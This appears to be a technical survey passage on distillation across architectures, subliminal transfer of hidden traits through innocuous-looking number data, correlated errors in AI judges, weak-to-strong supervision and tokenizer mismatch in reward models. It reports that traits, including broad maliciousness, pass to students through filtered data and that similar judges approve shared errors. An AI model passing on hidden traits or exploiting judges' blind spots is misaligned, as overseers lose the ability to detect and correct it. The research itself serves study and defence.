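where both sums run over positions up to t. The weight is high where a key matches the query. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, put this at 134 MB for Llama-3.2-1B after 4,096 tokens.

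Recurrent networks, which include state-space models and linear attention, replace the growing store with a state of fixed size. In the simplest linear attention, the state is a matrix S, and each token adds to it:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ, o_t = S_tᵀ q_t.

All tokens write to the same matrix, so those with similar keys interfere with one another. Newer versions such as Gated DeltaNet decay old content and overwrite entries selectively. Hybrid models use a recurrent design in most layers or heads and ordinary attention in the rest.

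### Matching features needs a learned map

Training a student on the teacher's outputs works for any pair of architectures, but the outputs reveal little about how the teacher reached them. Feature matching also trains the student to reproduce the teacher's intermediate activations, but the two networks' activations often differ in size. In one typical pairing, a convolutional network has 256 features at each of 196 image positions and a transformer has 768, so one set can't be subtracted directly from the other.

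Even when the teacher and student have the same number of features, comparing them directly can fail because the order of the features is arbitrary. Suppose the teacher's first feature detects fur and its second detects wheels, while the student has the same two features in reverse order. For a photo of a cat, the teacher's activations are (1, 0) and the student's are (0, 1). The squared distance is 2, although both networks have detected fur. The usual solution is to train a map M together with the student and minimise ‖h_T − M(h_S)‖², where h_T and h_S are the teacher's and student's features. M can learn to swap the two features, so the difference in order no longer adds to the loss. M can't restore a distinction that the student's features lack, so the student still has to learn to detect fur.

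In *Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation* (2022), Liu, Cao and colleagues used two such maps to distil image transformers into convolutional networks. They first measured how similar the networks' features were after a simple linear map. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.6 and 0.7 for networks of the same type and typically below 0.55 for networks of different types.

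Liu and colleagues' attention-space projector converts the student's features into queries, keys and values, computes attention from them and compares the result with the teacher's attention. To match the teacher's attention, the student's convolutional features must contain information about how distant parts of the image relate. The feature-space projector maps the student's features at each position to the teacher's features at the same position. Liu and colleagues also trained a third network to distinguish the student's features from the teacher's on distorted images, and trained the student to produce features that this network could not distinguish. The projectors and the third network are not needed after training.

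On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the student ResNet50 scored 76.3% without a teacher, 77.5% with output matching and 78.9% with the full method. The teacher scored 84.2%, so the full method closed about a third of the gap. On the smaller CIFAR-100, the student's three scores were 85.0%, 86.7% and 88.1%, and the teacher's was 92.5%. Feature matching was especially useful where the outputs carry little information. In a yes-or-no test of whether a face image is genuine, a small student's error rate was 1.6% with output matching and 1.3% with the full method.

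In *Cross-Architecture Distillation for Face Recognition*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue that the same position in a transformer's features and a convolutional network's draws on different regions of the image. The feature-space projector matches features position by position, so it can train the student's features for one part of a face on the teacher's description of another. Most of the standard distillation methods they tried worked less well with a transformer teacher than with a convolutional one, even though the transformer was slightly more accurate. Their method learns a set of reference points, located relative to facial landmarks, and gathers features around them from both networks. This relies on faces having much the same layout.

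### Which skills survive in language models

Language models are a harder test, because much of what a transformer does depends on looking back at earlier tokens. Bick and colleagues converted Llama-3.2-1B into students that replace some or all of its 512 attention heads with state-space units. They trained each student on 12 billion tokens of educational and mathematical text, first to reproduce the output of each of the teacher's layers and then to match the teacher's next-token distribution. In the table, the first two columns give average scores as a percentage of the teacher's. The last two give accuracy at extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) and at looking up a value in a list of made-up pairs.

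| Model | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks | SWDE (%) | Pair lookup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100 | 100 | 78.6 | 99.3 |
| Student, no attention heads | 101.4 | 49.2 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| Student, 10 attention heads | 101.3 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| Student, all 512 attention heads | 103.0 | 98.2 | 75.3 | 99.4 |

The student without attention kept its score on factual and commonsense questions but lost most of its retrieval ability. In the control (last row), a student with the teacher's own architecture lost almost nothing in distillation, so the drop in retrieval comes from the change of architecture. (The knowledge scores can exceed 100% because the final stage also used a larger Llama as a teacher.) A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave similar results, with 52% of the teacher's retrieval score without attention heads and 96% with ten.

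Bick and colleagues chose the ten heads by switching off each head in the teacher and measuring how much performance on pair lookup dropped. Such heads work together. In a list with entries like "scallops: 50", "gather" heads collect each entry's content at the line break after it, and "aggregate" heads search the line breaks for the entry that matches the question. The choice of heads matters more than their number, since a student that kept 96 heads in three evenly spaced layers reached only 82% of the teacher's retrieval score.

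Other published students show a similar pattern. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested several students on a set of maths benchmarks and on finding "needles", which are short facts hidden in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last row shows their own student, which keeps 9 of its teacher's 36 attention layers.

| Student | Teacher | Needles: teacher → student (%) | Maths: teacher → student (%) |
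|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 → 0.1 | 49.0 → 10.6 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8 → 67.9 | 36.0 → 21.6 |
| HypeNet-5B | Qwen3-4B | 99.9 → 58.0 | 58.5 → 6.4 |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | Qwen3-4B, reasoning at length | 99.9 → 100.0 | 81.1 → 67.6 |

OPAL-Qwen3 trained on 3 billion tokens, including 2 billion that it wrote itself and the teacher gave feedback on, token by token. The training prompts included artificial retrieval tasks, so its perfect score on the needle test partly reflects training on similar tasks. It kept 87% of its teacher's score on commonsense questions, a smaller share than Bick and colleagues' students kept on similar tests. Very long texts remain difficult for hybrids. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025), a student with a quarter of its attention layers could find needles in texts much longer than those it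 trained on, but at 131,072 tokens its accuracy fell more than its teacher's.

### What a fixed state cannot hold

A network with a fixed-size state cannot reproduce some of the teacher's behaviour, such as reliably copying long texts. Suppose the state has B bits, so it can take at most 2^B values. The network reads L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens and must then repeat them. Its answer depends only on its state after reading, so it has at most 2^B possible answers. But there are D^L possible texts, each with a different correct answer. If all texts are equally likely, the probability of a perfect copy is at most 2^B / D^L. With a 10-bit state and 12 random binary digits, this bound is 1,024 / 4,096, or 25%.

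Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove this and conclude that the network fails more than half the time if B is less than L · log₂ D − 1. Extra parameters don't help, because the weights are fixed before the text arrives. Better feedback doesn't help either, because if two texts leave the student in the same state, it gives both the same next-token distribution, even if the teacher's distributions for them are completely different. This is the collision f(x) = f(x′) again, but in the student instead of the overseer.

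The limit applies to arbitrary text that the network must keep in full. Ordinary prose takes fewer bits because it is partly predictable. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of natural passages, the largest state-space model they tested could no longer copy any passage of length 300. State-space models did well at finding a phrase in a long string if they saw the phrase before the string, because they could then ignore everything that did not match.

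This limit does not explain the attention-free Llama student's retrieval failures on SWDE, whose web pages are shorter than 10,000 tokens. The student has 512 units, each with a state of 64 · 64 numbers, which comes to about 34 million bits at 16 bits per number. A random token from Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the state could in principle hold nearly 2 million tokens.

No real network uses every bit of its state, so the practical limit is lower. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured this limit by training small networks directly on pair lookup. The number of pairs the networks could retrieve grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers. Changing the number of parameters without changing the state size made little difference. For a single layer of a language model, this ratio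 gives about 3,600 pairs, and a layer trained on lists of 4,096 pairs retrieved 3,442. Each layer of the attention-free Llama student has a state of about the same size but uses a different update rule.

### Why a gap remains

A student may fall short of its teacher because its architecture cannot represent the teacher's behaviour, because the training signal does not specify that behaviour, or because optimisation does not find the weights that would produce it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the student's final score does not show which one is responsible.

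Giving the student the same architecture as the teacher rules out a difference in architecture as the cause of any disagreement, since the student could then match the teacher perfectly by copying its weights. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) used this setup. The student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of new images when both were tiny networks that read handwritten digits, but agreement stayed below 80% for ResNet-56, a deeper network trained on CIFAR-100.

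Stanton and colleagues then asked whether the student had seen too few examples. If so, it should match the teacher on its training images and differ only on new ones. Adding 50,000 artificial images did improve agreement on new images, but agreement on the training images fell to 95%, so the student was not learning all the answers it had been shown. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after the usual 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000.

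In a test of optimisation, the student's weights started at a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, training ended in a poor solution. With 37.5%, agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%. A good solution existed and the signal was sufficient to reach it, but training from a random start did not find it.

A student can score well without agreeing closely with its teacher. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ResNet-56 on a small dataset, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and making it agree more closely reduced its accuracy. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. A student whose knowledge score is 101% of its teacher's may therefore still answer many of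 the questions differently.

When the architectures differ, the student can't simply copy the teacher's weights, so researchers need other tests. Direct training on the missing skill can show that an architecture is capable of it. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a linear-attention model a passage of 4,096 tokens and asked it to predict each token of a second copy. It was right about 50% of the time, no better than when it had not seen the passage. After training on copying, the same model scored 99.8%. Its state was no larger, so lack of memory had not been the problem. (Failure after direct training would prove less, because optimisation might be at fault. Better evidence of a memory limit is a score that rises with the size of the state while everything else stays the same.)

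Lindqvist and Orvieto's model learned from ordinary text rather than from a teacher, but its failure shows that such text provides only a weak signal for learning retrieval. In their sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. A transformer trained on the same text did learn to copy, so the text provided some signal. Repeating sentences and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points, but made prediction of general text slightly worse. Distillation on similar text presumably has the same weakness, since few of the teacher's predictions there depend on retrieval.

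Initialization matters for these students too. Copying the teacher's attention weights into a Gated DeltaNet layer doesn't determine how quickly the layer's state should fade or how strongly each token should write to it. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates both from the teacher. If a teacher head attends d tokens back on average, the method sets the fading so that half of the state's content remains after d tokens. It then briefly trains each layer to match the teacher's. In representative runs, students initialized this way needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens of subsequent training to match the quality of students with default settings.

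After 700 million tokens of training, a student of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 64.4% on short tasks, almost equal to the teacher's 64.8%. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the student scored only 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 86.2%. Much longer training on different data brought the RULER score into the teacher's range. This suggests that the architecture had not caused the low score, though the experiment can't separate the effect of longer training from that of the new data.

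A student trained on fixed text gets no feedback on the states it enters after its own mistakes, and these mistakes can build up in a long answer. To test whether this gap in the training signal matters, Raje and colleagues trained copies of one hybrid student on 400 million tokens from three sources. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths contest, the student scored 33.3% after training on its own writing, 17.5% with the teacher's writing and 17.1% with existing text. Feedback on the student's own text helped, but that training also used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison covered only maths, so it does not show whether retrieval needs the same kind of feedback.

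A signal can also leave out behaviour that developers added to the teacher late in its training. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) converts transformers using educational web text and warns that this may weaken their instruction-following and alignment, a shortcoming it attributes to all existing methods for distilling transformers into hybrids. Web text contains few requests that a model should refuse, so the teacher's predictions on it give the student little information about when to refuse.

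## Hidden traits and shared errors that pass between similar models

A student that lacks its teacher's vocabulary or attention heads usually learns less from it. That can be an advantage, because a teacher's outputs also carry habits and mistakes that its developers never meant to pass on. A student that closely resembles the teacher tends to pick up more of them.

### Numbers from a teacher that likes owls

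Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a fresh copy of the model, without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been given a favourite animal had no such effect. They call this transfer of a trait subliminal learning.

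Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Another teacher had become broadly malicious as a side effect of learning to write insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its replies, but its student still gave harmful answers to roughly 10% of unrelated questions.

Cloud and colleagues tried teacher and student pairs drawn from several OpenAI models and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The preference passed reliably only between copies of the same model, except that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could also influence each other. These two share an initialisation, the random weights a network has before training.

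Even when the teacher and student are copies of the same model, the student can pick up a different preference from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how much the probability of each possible answer rose in the student. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer rose more than the teacher's own. The student can also fail to pick up whether the teacher loved or hated something. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, asked students which animal they loved. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude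 did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers after a loving teacher and 3% after a hating one.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights θ, and a small change d gives the teacher its trait. Let f be the list of a model's outputs on the number prompts, and let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. For a small d, the teacher's outputs are

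f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ) + Jd.

The student minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. With a learning rate η, its first step is

step = ηJᵀ[f(θ + d) − f(θ)] ≈ ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

d · step ≈ η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step of gradient descent, d points straight down the loss for that trait, and the student's step can't increase this loss to first order. (Language models use the KL divergence instead of squared error. That puts a matrix of non-negative weightings between Jᵀ and J, and the conclusion stays the same.)

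A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a hidden trait can pass between similar models. Its output on number prompts is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both weights start at 0 in teacher and student. The teacher's b moves to 1, so its number output also becomes 1. To match that output, the student raises both weights equally and ends with a = b = 0.5, so it learns half the teacher's liking for owls from the numbers alone.

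Now let the student start from different weights φ, with outputs g(φ) and Jacobian K. Its first step becomes

step ≈ ηKᵀ[f(θ) − g(φ) + Jd].

The first two terms in the brackets no longer cancel, so most of the step may go into copying ordinary differences between the models. Comparing the student with a control student, whose teacher lacks the trait, removes this part and leaves ηKᵀJd. The inner product of this remainder with d is η(Kd)·(Jd). The guarantee fails because this is a product of two different vectors rather than a square, so it can be negative. If the second student's number output is a − b, matching the teacher requires raising a and lowering b, so the student learns to dislike owls. For models of different sizes, even the inner product is undefined, because d doesn't correspond to any change in the student's weights.

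This argument removes the reason to expect transfer between different models, but transfer could still happen, since two models trained on similar text might link numbers and animals in similar ways.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested how a student model's initial weights affect what it learns from a teacher, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. Besides its ten digit outputs, the network has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher saw only random noise and copied only the teacher's extra outputs, yet it classified 75.2% of real digits correctly. A student with different initial weights scored 9.5%, about as good as guessing. When Li and colleagues froze the layers that feed both sets of outputs, accuracy was 8.4%, so the transfer depended on training those layers.

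Starting from the same weights isn't always enough for a trait to pass from teacher to student. The derivation covers only the first step, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, point out that later steps may drift away from d, especially if the teacher has moved far. The outputs must also reflect the relevant part of d, because Jd is zero for any change that doesn't affect them. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. Each student started from the weights its teacher had before learning the confusion. A small fully connected network confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as its teacher, while a convolutional network hardly ever did.

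In language models, the links between numbers and animals seem to be accidents of a particular set of weights. Amjith and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which raising a model's probability of "owl" also raised that of "087". *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise barely changed the model's preferences but strengthened subliminal learning, as one would expect if the noise created more accidental links.

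### Two studies of different base models

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect does not cross between models. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, two chat models from different developers. They asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal and sampled 5,000 answers in total. The table gives the share of answers that named the teacher's favourite, first for the untrained model and then for the student.

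| Teacher and student | Cat (%) | Dog (%) | Tiger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teaches Qwen | 2.0 → 1.2 | 10.1 → 5.2 | 8.4 → 2.6 |
| Qwen teaches OLMo | 1.5 → 1.7 | 11.9 → 13.2 | 11.3 → 6.2 |

Training a copy of Qwen on numbers from the original model raised the copy's rate of preferring cats from 2.0% to 67.7%. Qwen models of four other sizes, trained on the same numbers, ended between 3.7 percentage points below and 0.7 points above their starting rates.

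Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors, which are fixed lists of values that shift a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Telling the teacher to love cats acts much like adding such a vector. The vector affects how the teacher talks about animals and, less visibly, which numbers it chooses. A student built from the same model learns a similar vector because it helps predict those numbers. Subtracting the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers removed nearly all the effect. The vector for the same animal in another model may not affect numbers in the same way. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers of a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

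Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached the opposite conclusion in October. They worked with small base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, from the Pythia and OLMo families. Some of these models share their initial weights, the order of their training data or their training corpus, so Tang and colleagues could vary each separately. They trained students on numbers under many settings and measured the probability each student gave to the teacher's animal as its next word. In the table, the middle column is the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student. The last column is the median gain of these successful students over their matched controls, in percentage points.

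| Teacher and student | Above all controls (%) | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, other data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, other initialisation and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, other corpus | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo, other initialisation and corpus | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

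Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. Tang and colleagues therefore conclude that transfer does not require a shared initialisation, corpus, size or architecture. Sharing an initialisation clearly helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it made no visible difference once the corpora differed.

### What could reconcile them

Tang and colleagues looked for any transfer across thousands of runs, whereas Blank and colleagues checked whether a standard recipe produced a noticeable preference. If each of the six OLMo–Qwen combinations had a 14% chance of success, all six would fail about 40% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). The gains Tang and colleagues found between different models were also mostly small.

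Small gains would have been hard to see in the first study because it compared students with the untrained model instead of with students trained on neutral numbers. Several rates fell sharply after training. If training on numbers generally lowers the rate for dogs, that drop could hide a small gain. Sampled one-word answers are also a coarser measure than probabilities. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that many students reply "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mention the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

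Whether a trait passes from teacher to student depends heavily on the training recipe, even when both are the same model. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When they updated all of the student's weights, it named the cat 3% of the time. When they froze the weights and trained only a very small add-on to each layer, a method called low-rank adaptation, it did so 87% of the time. More distinct examples also strengthened the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect weakens or vanishes when the model's general instructions during testing differ from those during training. So if one recipe fails to pass a trait between two different models, that is weak evidence that every recipe would fail. Feng and colleagues did get weak transfer between different base models.

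Tokenizers may explain part of the difference. Pythia and the older OLMo models split text in similar ways, while Qwen splits numbers into single digits. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, gave a model a favourite animal without using a teacher, by leaving selected numbers out of its training. This worked best in models with single tokens for multi-digit numbers. But Qwen models of different sizes share a tokenizer and still failed to influence each other, so tokenizers can't explain all of it.

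The signal that carries a trait may also differ between models. Tang and colleagues replaced their teachers' number sequences with random ones that preserved only how often each number occurred. In Pythia, these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Shuffling the numbers from larger chat models largely removes the effect, so in those models the signal depends more on the order of the numbers. A different model might pick up frequencies more easily than order, but nobody has tested this directly, and Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers vary even between models that differ only in random seed.

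Some of the evidence that traits pass between different models comes from data that reveals the trait. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues gave students the teacher's full next-token distribution on ordinary text. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the distribution includes the probability of the word "bear", so a student can learn the preference directly from it. In a related experiment, they left animal names out of the loss, and almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Feng and colleagues give a similar account of "phantom transfer", in which a preference crosses model families through ordinary written answers. Careful readers can often find traces of the preference in those answers.

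Hidden traits can pass between models that don't share an initialisation, but transfer through numbers alone is much weaker without a shared model. Choosing a teacher from another family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Similarity also matters when one model judges another's answers. Suppose a judge answers each four-option question itself and approves any reply that matches its own. The judge and the model being tested each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge approves about 7% of the model's wrong answers, because it must also be wrong (20%) and pick the same one of three wrong options (one third). If they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the judge approves 60% of the model's wrong answers. The judge answers 80% of questions correctly in both cases, so testing its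 accuracy would not reveal the problem. Training the model on the judge's approvals would then reinforce the errors they share.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so choosing a judge from another developer may help less than hoped.

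Judges also favour models that resemble them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this to other models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would predict, and found that judges give higher scores to models whose errors are more similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' capability. Part of such a score therefore reflects similarity to the judge rather than the quality of the answer.

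### Weak supervisors and stronger students

An overseer that is weaker than the learner will make mistakes the learner could avoid. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The larger model consistently outperformed its supervisor. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model with a loss that reinforced its own confident answers, performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

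If the student had copied its supervisor perfectly, it would have learned every mistake. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies Are Virtue*, explain the gain by differences between the two models' features. In their setting, each model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its features. The supervisor has d_w independent features and learns its weights from n correct labels with random noise of variance σ². The student has d_s features, shares d_b of them with the supervisor, and learns from N labels that the supervisor produced. When n is large, their expected squared errors are roughly

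supervisor: (σ²/n) · d_w

student: (σ²/n) · [d_b + (d_s/N) · (d_w − d_b)].

Noise in the supervisor's training labels leaves a small error in the weight it gives each feature. If the student has the same feature, it can reproduce this error exactly, and more labels from the supervisor only make the copy more precise. An error in a feature the student lacks acts like random noise and averages out over many labels, because it is uncorrelated with anything the student represents.

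Suppose the supervisor has 20 features, the student has 10, and the supervisor produces 1,000 labels. In units of σ²/n, the supervisor's error is 20. If the two models share five features, the student's error is 5 + 0.01 · 15 = 5.15. If they share all ten of the student's features, it is 10.1. A student with exactly the supervisor's 20 features would have an error of 20, no better than the supervisor's.

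These formulas assume that either set of features can express the right answer almost perfectly, so the difference between the models does no harm. Without this assumption, the student also averages out correct information that depends on features only the supervisor has. In this setting, correct information and the supervisor's errors both reach the student through the shared features, so a more similar supervisor passes on more of both. The best degree of similarity depends on which of the two is larger.

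Goel and colleagues found that student language models gained more from weak supervisors whose knowledge complemented their own. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve, which would reduce this benefit. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may also find human supervisors' errors especially easy to imitate, because they will have learned from so much human text.

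## Reward models that split the text into different tokens

A reward model from another family may share fewer errors with the policy, but it will usually have a different tokenizer. This causes little trouble in ordinary RLHF, because the training system decodes the policy's answer into plain text, the reward model splits that text with its own tokenizer, and the policy receives one score for the whole answer.

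Many systems sample several answers to the same prompt and give each an advantage A, which is its score minus the group's average, often divided by the standard deviation. They then move the policy's weights in the direction

A · Σ ∇ log π(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)), with the sum running over the answer's tokens.

Every token has the same A, so there is no need to match the reward model's tokens to the policy's. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) train models from several families side by side and pass scores between them without any tokenizer processing.

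When the whole answer gets a single score, one wrong step in a 500-token solution counts against all 500 tokens. Differences between tokenizers start to matter when a training method scores parts of an answer, sends gradients through the reward model, or converts the policy's text back into tokens before the update.

### Sharing credit among tokens

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses an ordinary language model as the reward model. The more probable the policy's text is under that model, the higher the reward. For a whole answer, the method averages the log-probabilities over the reward model's own tokens, so the two models' tokens don't have to be aligned. Another version rewards each of the policy's tokens separately, so it has to divide the reward model's log-probabilities among tokens with different boundaries.

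Suppose the policy splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the scorer splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", with log-probabilities of −2.1 and −0.4. The example adapts one from Gorbett and Shirazi, with made-up numbers. Their rule divides each scorer token's log-probability among the policy tokens it overlaps, in proportion to the characters they share. "Un" contains two of the seven letters in "unhappi", so it gets 2/7 · (−2.1) = −0.6. "Happiness" gets the remaining −1.5 plus the −0.4 from "ness", for a total of −1.9. The table compares this rule with others.

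| Rule | "un" | "happiness" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by character overlap | −0.6 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| Average the overlapping scorer tokens | −2.1 | −1.25 | −3.35 |
| Divide the word's total equally | −1.25 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| Zero where the boundaries differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging counts "unhappi" one and a half times and "ness" only half, so the total is wrong. If the policy had split the word as the scorer does, the same rule would have given −2.5. The extra −0.85 is spurious because it depends on where the tokenizers cut the word, not on what the policy wrote.

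A log-probability of zero means a probability of 1, so assigning zero to mismatched tokens would give the highest possible score to tokens that the scorer could not evaluate. Gorbett and Shirazi assign zero to whitespace and to tokens with no counterpart, but they also leave these positions out of the comparison between answers. The positions therefore contribute no gradient, so the method loses their signal but doesn't introduce a false one.

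Dividing the score by character count preserves the total, but each token's share is only a guess. The scorer may have given "un" a probability near 1 and "happi" a low one, yet "un" would still get 2/7 of the penalty. Comparing answers position by position, with the tenth token of one answer set against the tenth token of the others, causes another problem. A policy token that covers three scorer tokens gets the sum of their log-probabilities, so it can look worse than a shorter token just because it contains more text.

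The method works reasonably well despite the mismatch. Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with several scorers and had two larger models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model won 70% of comparisons with a Gemma scorer, 63% when it served as its own scorer, and 56% when the scorer had random weights. The Gemma model was also much larger, so being a better scorer may have made up for any damage from the mismatch.

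### Words, phrases and sentences

Larger units avoid many of the conflicts, because tokenizers disagree less often about where a word or sentence ends. Liu and colleagues add up the log-probabilities within each word and divide the total equally among the learner's tokens, as in the third row of the table. They use this to estimate how likely one model was to write a given text, so that another model can learn from the text. The estimate goes into the denominator of a probability ratio, where an error of 0.5 in the logarithm changes the ratio by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is why they call the method an approximation. The method also defines words by the spaces around them, so it would be little use in Chinese or Japanese.

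Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, score each sentence by how much it changes the reward model's output. If the score is 1.0 before a sentence and 1.4 after it, the sentence's reward is 0.4. They put this reward on the policy token that contains the sentence's last character. The procedure works with any tokenizer, and when a sentence ends inside a token, the reward is at most a few characters away from the boundary.

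On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, a judge model preferred the policy trained on sentence rewards to one trained on whole-answer scores in 58.5% of comparisons, but in only 51.4% after a correction for length. It preferred the sentence-reward policy to one trained on token rewards in 53.4% of comparisons, or 62.8% after the correction. A policy trained by scoring sentences with a reward model that had only seen complete answers lost 76.5% of comparisons, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores for unfinished text. Their policy and reward model both come from the Llama 3 family and share a vocabulary, so the experiments show the value of sentence-sized feedback but don't test what happens when the two models split text into different tokens.

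The overseer can also quote the words it is judging. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward model writes a short critique and lists good and bad phrases copied from the answer. The training system finds these phrases in the answer and gives +1 to each token in a good phrase, −1 to each token in a bad one, and 0 to the rest. Since a quotation is plain text, the reward model's tokenizer doesn't matter. The policy's tokenizer still matters, because a phrase split into six tokens gets twice the total reward of the same phrase split into three.

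On a summarisation task, a policy trained with feedback on quoted phrases scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary. Training with a single score per answer gave 0.262, and labelling tokens individually gave 0.196. The individual labels covered about 70% of tokens, many of them words like "the" and "of", while the quoted phrases covered about 30%. Finer feedback can therefore give worse results, even without the added errors from a tokenizer mismatch.

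### Gradients through the reward model

Besides using the reward model for scores, some methods compute how its output would change with each possible token and adjust the policy's probabilities accordingly. This requires the reward model to represent every token the policy might write.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, apply this to diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Suppose the model gives token k a probability q_k at some blank. A reward model normally converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers E_k. Here it can receive the weighted average

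e = Σ q_k E_k,

which changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient of the reward shows which of them to raise. Reward models have only learned from real tokens, however, and their output becomes unreliable when e is a blend of many. Tejaswi and colleagues therefore use mostly the average where the diffusion model is confident and mostly a single sampled token where it is not.

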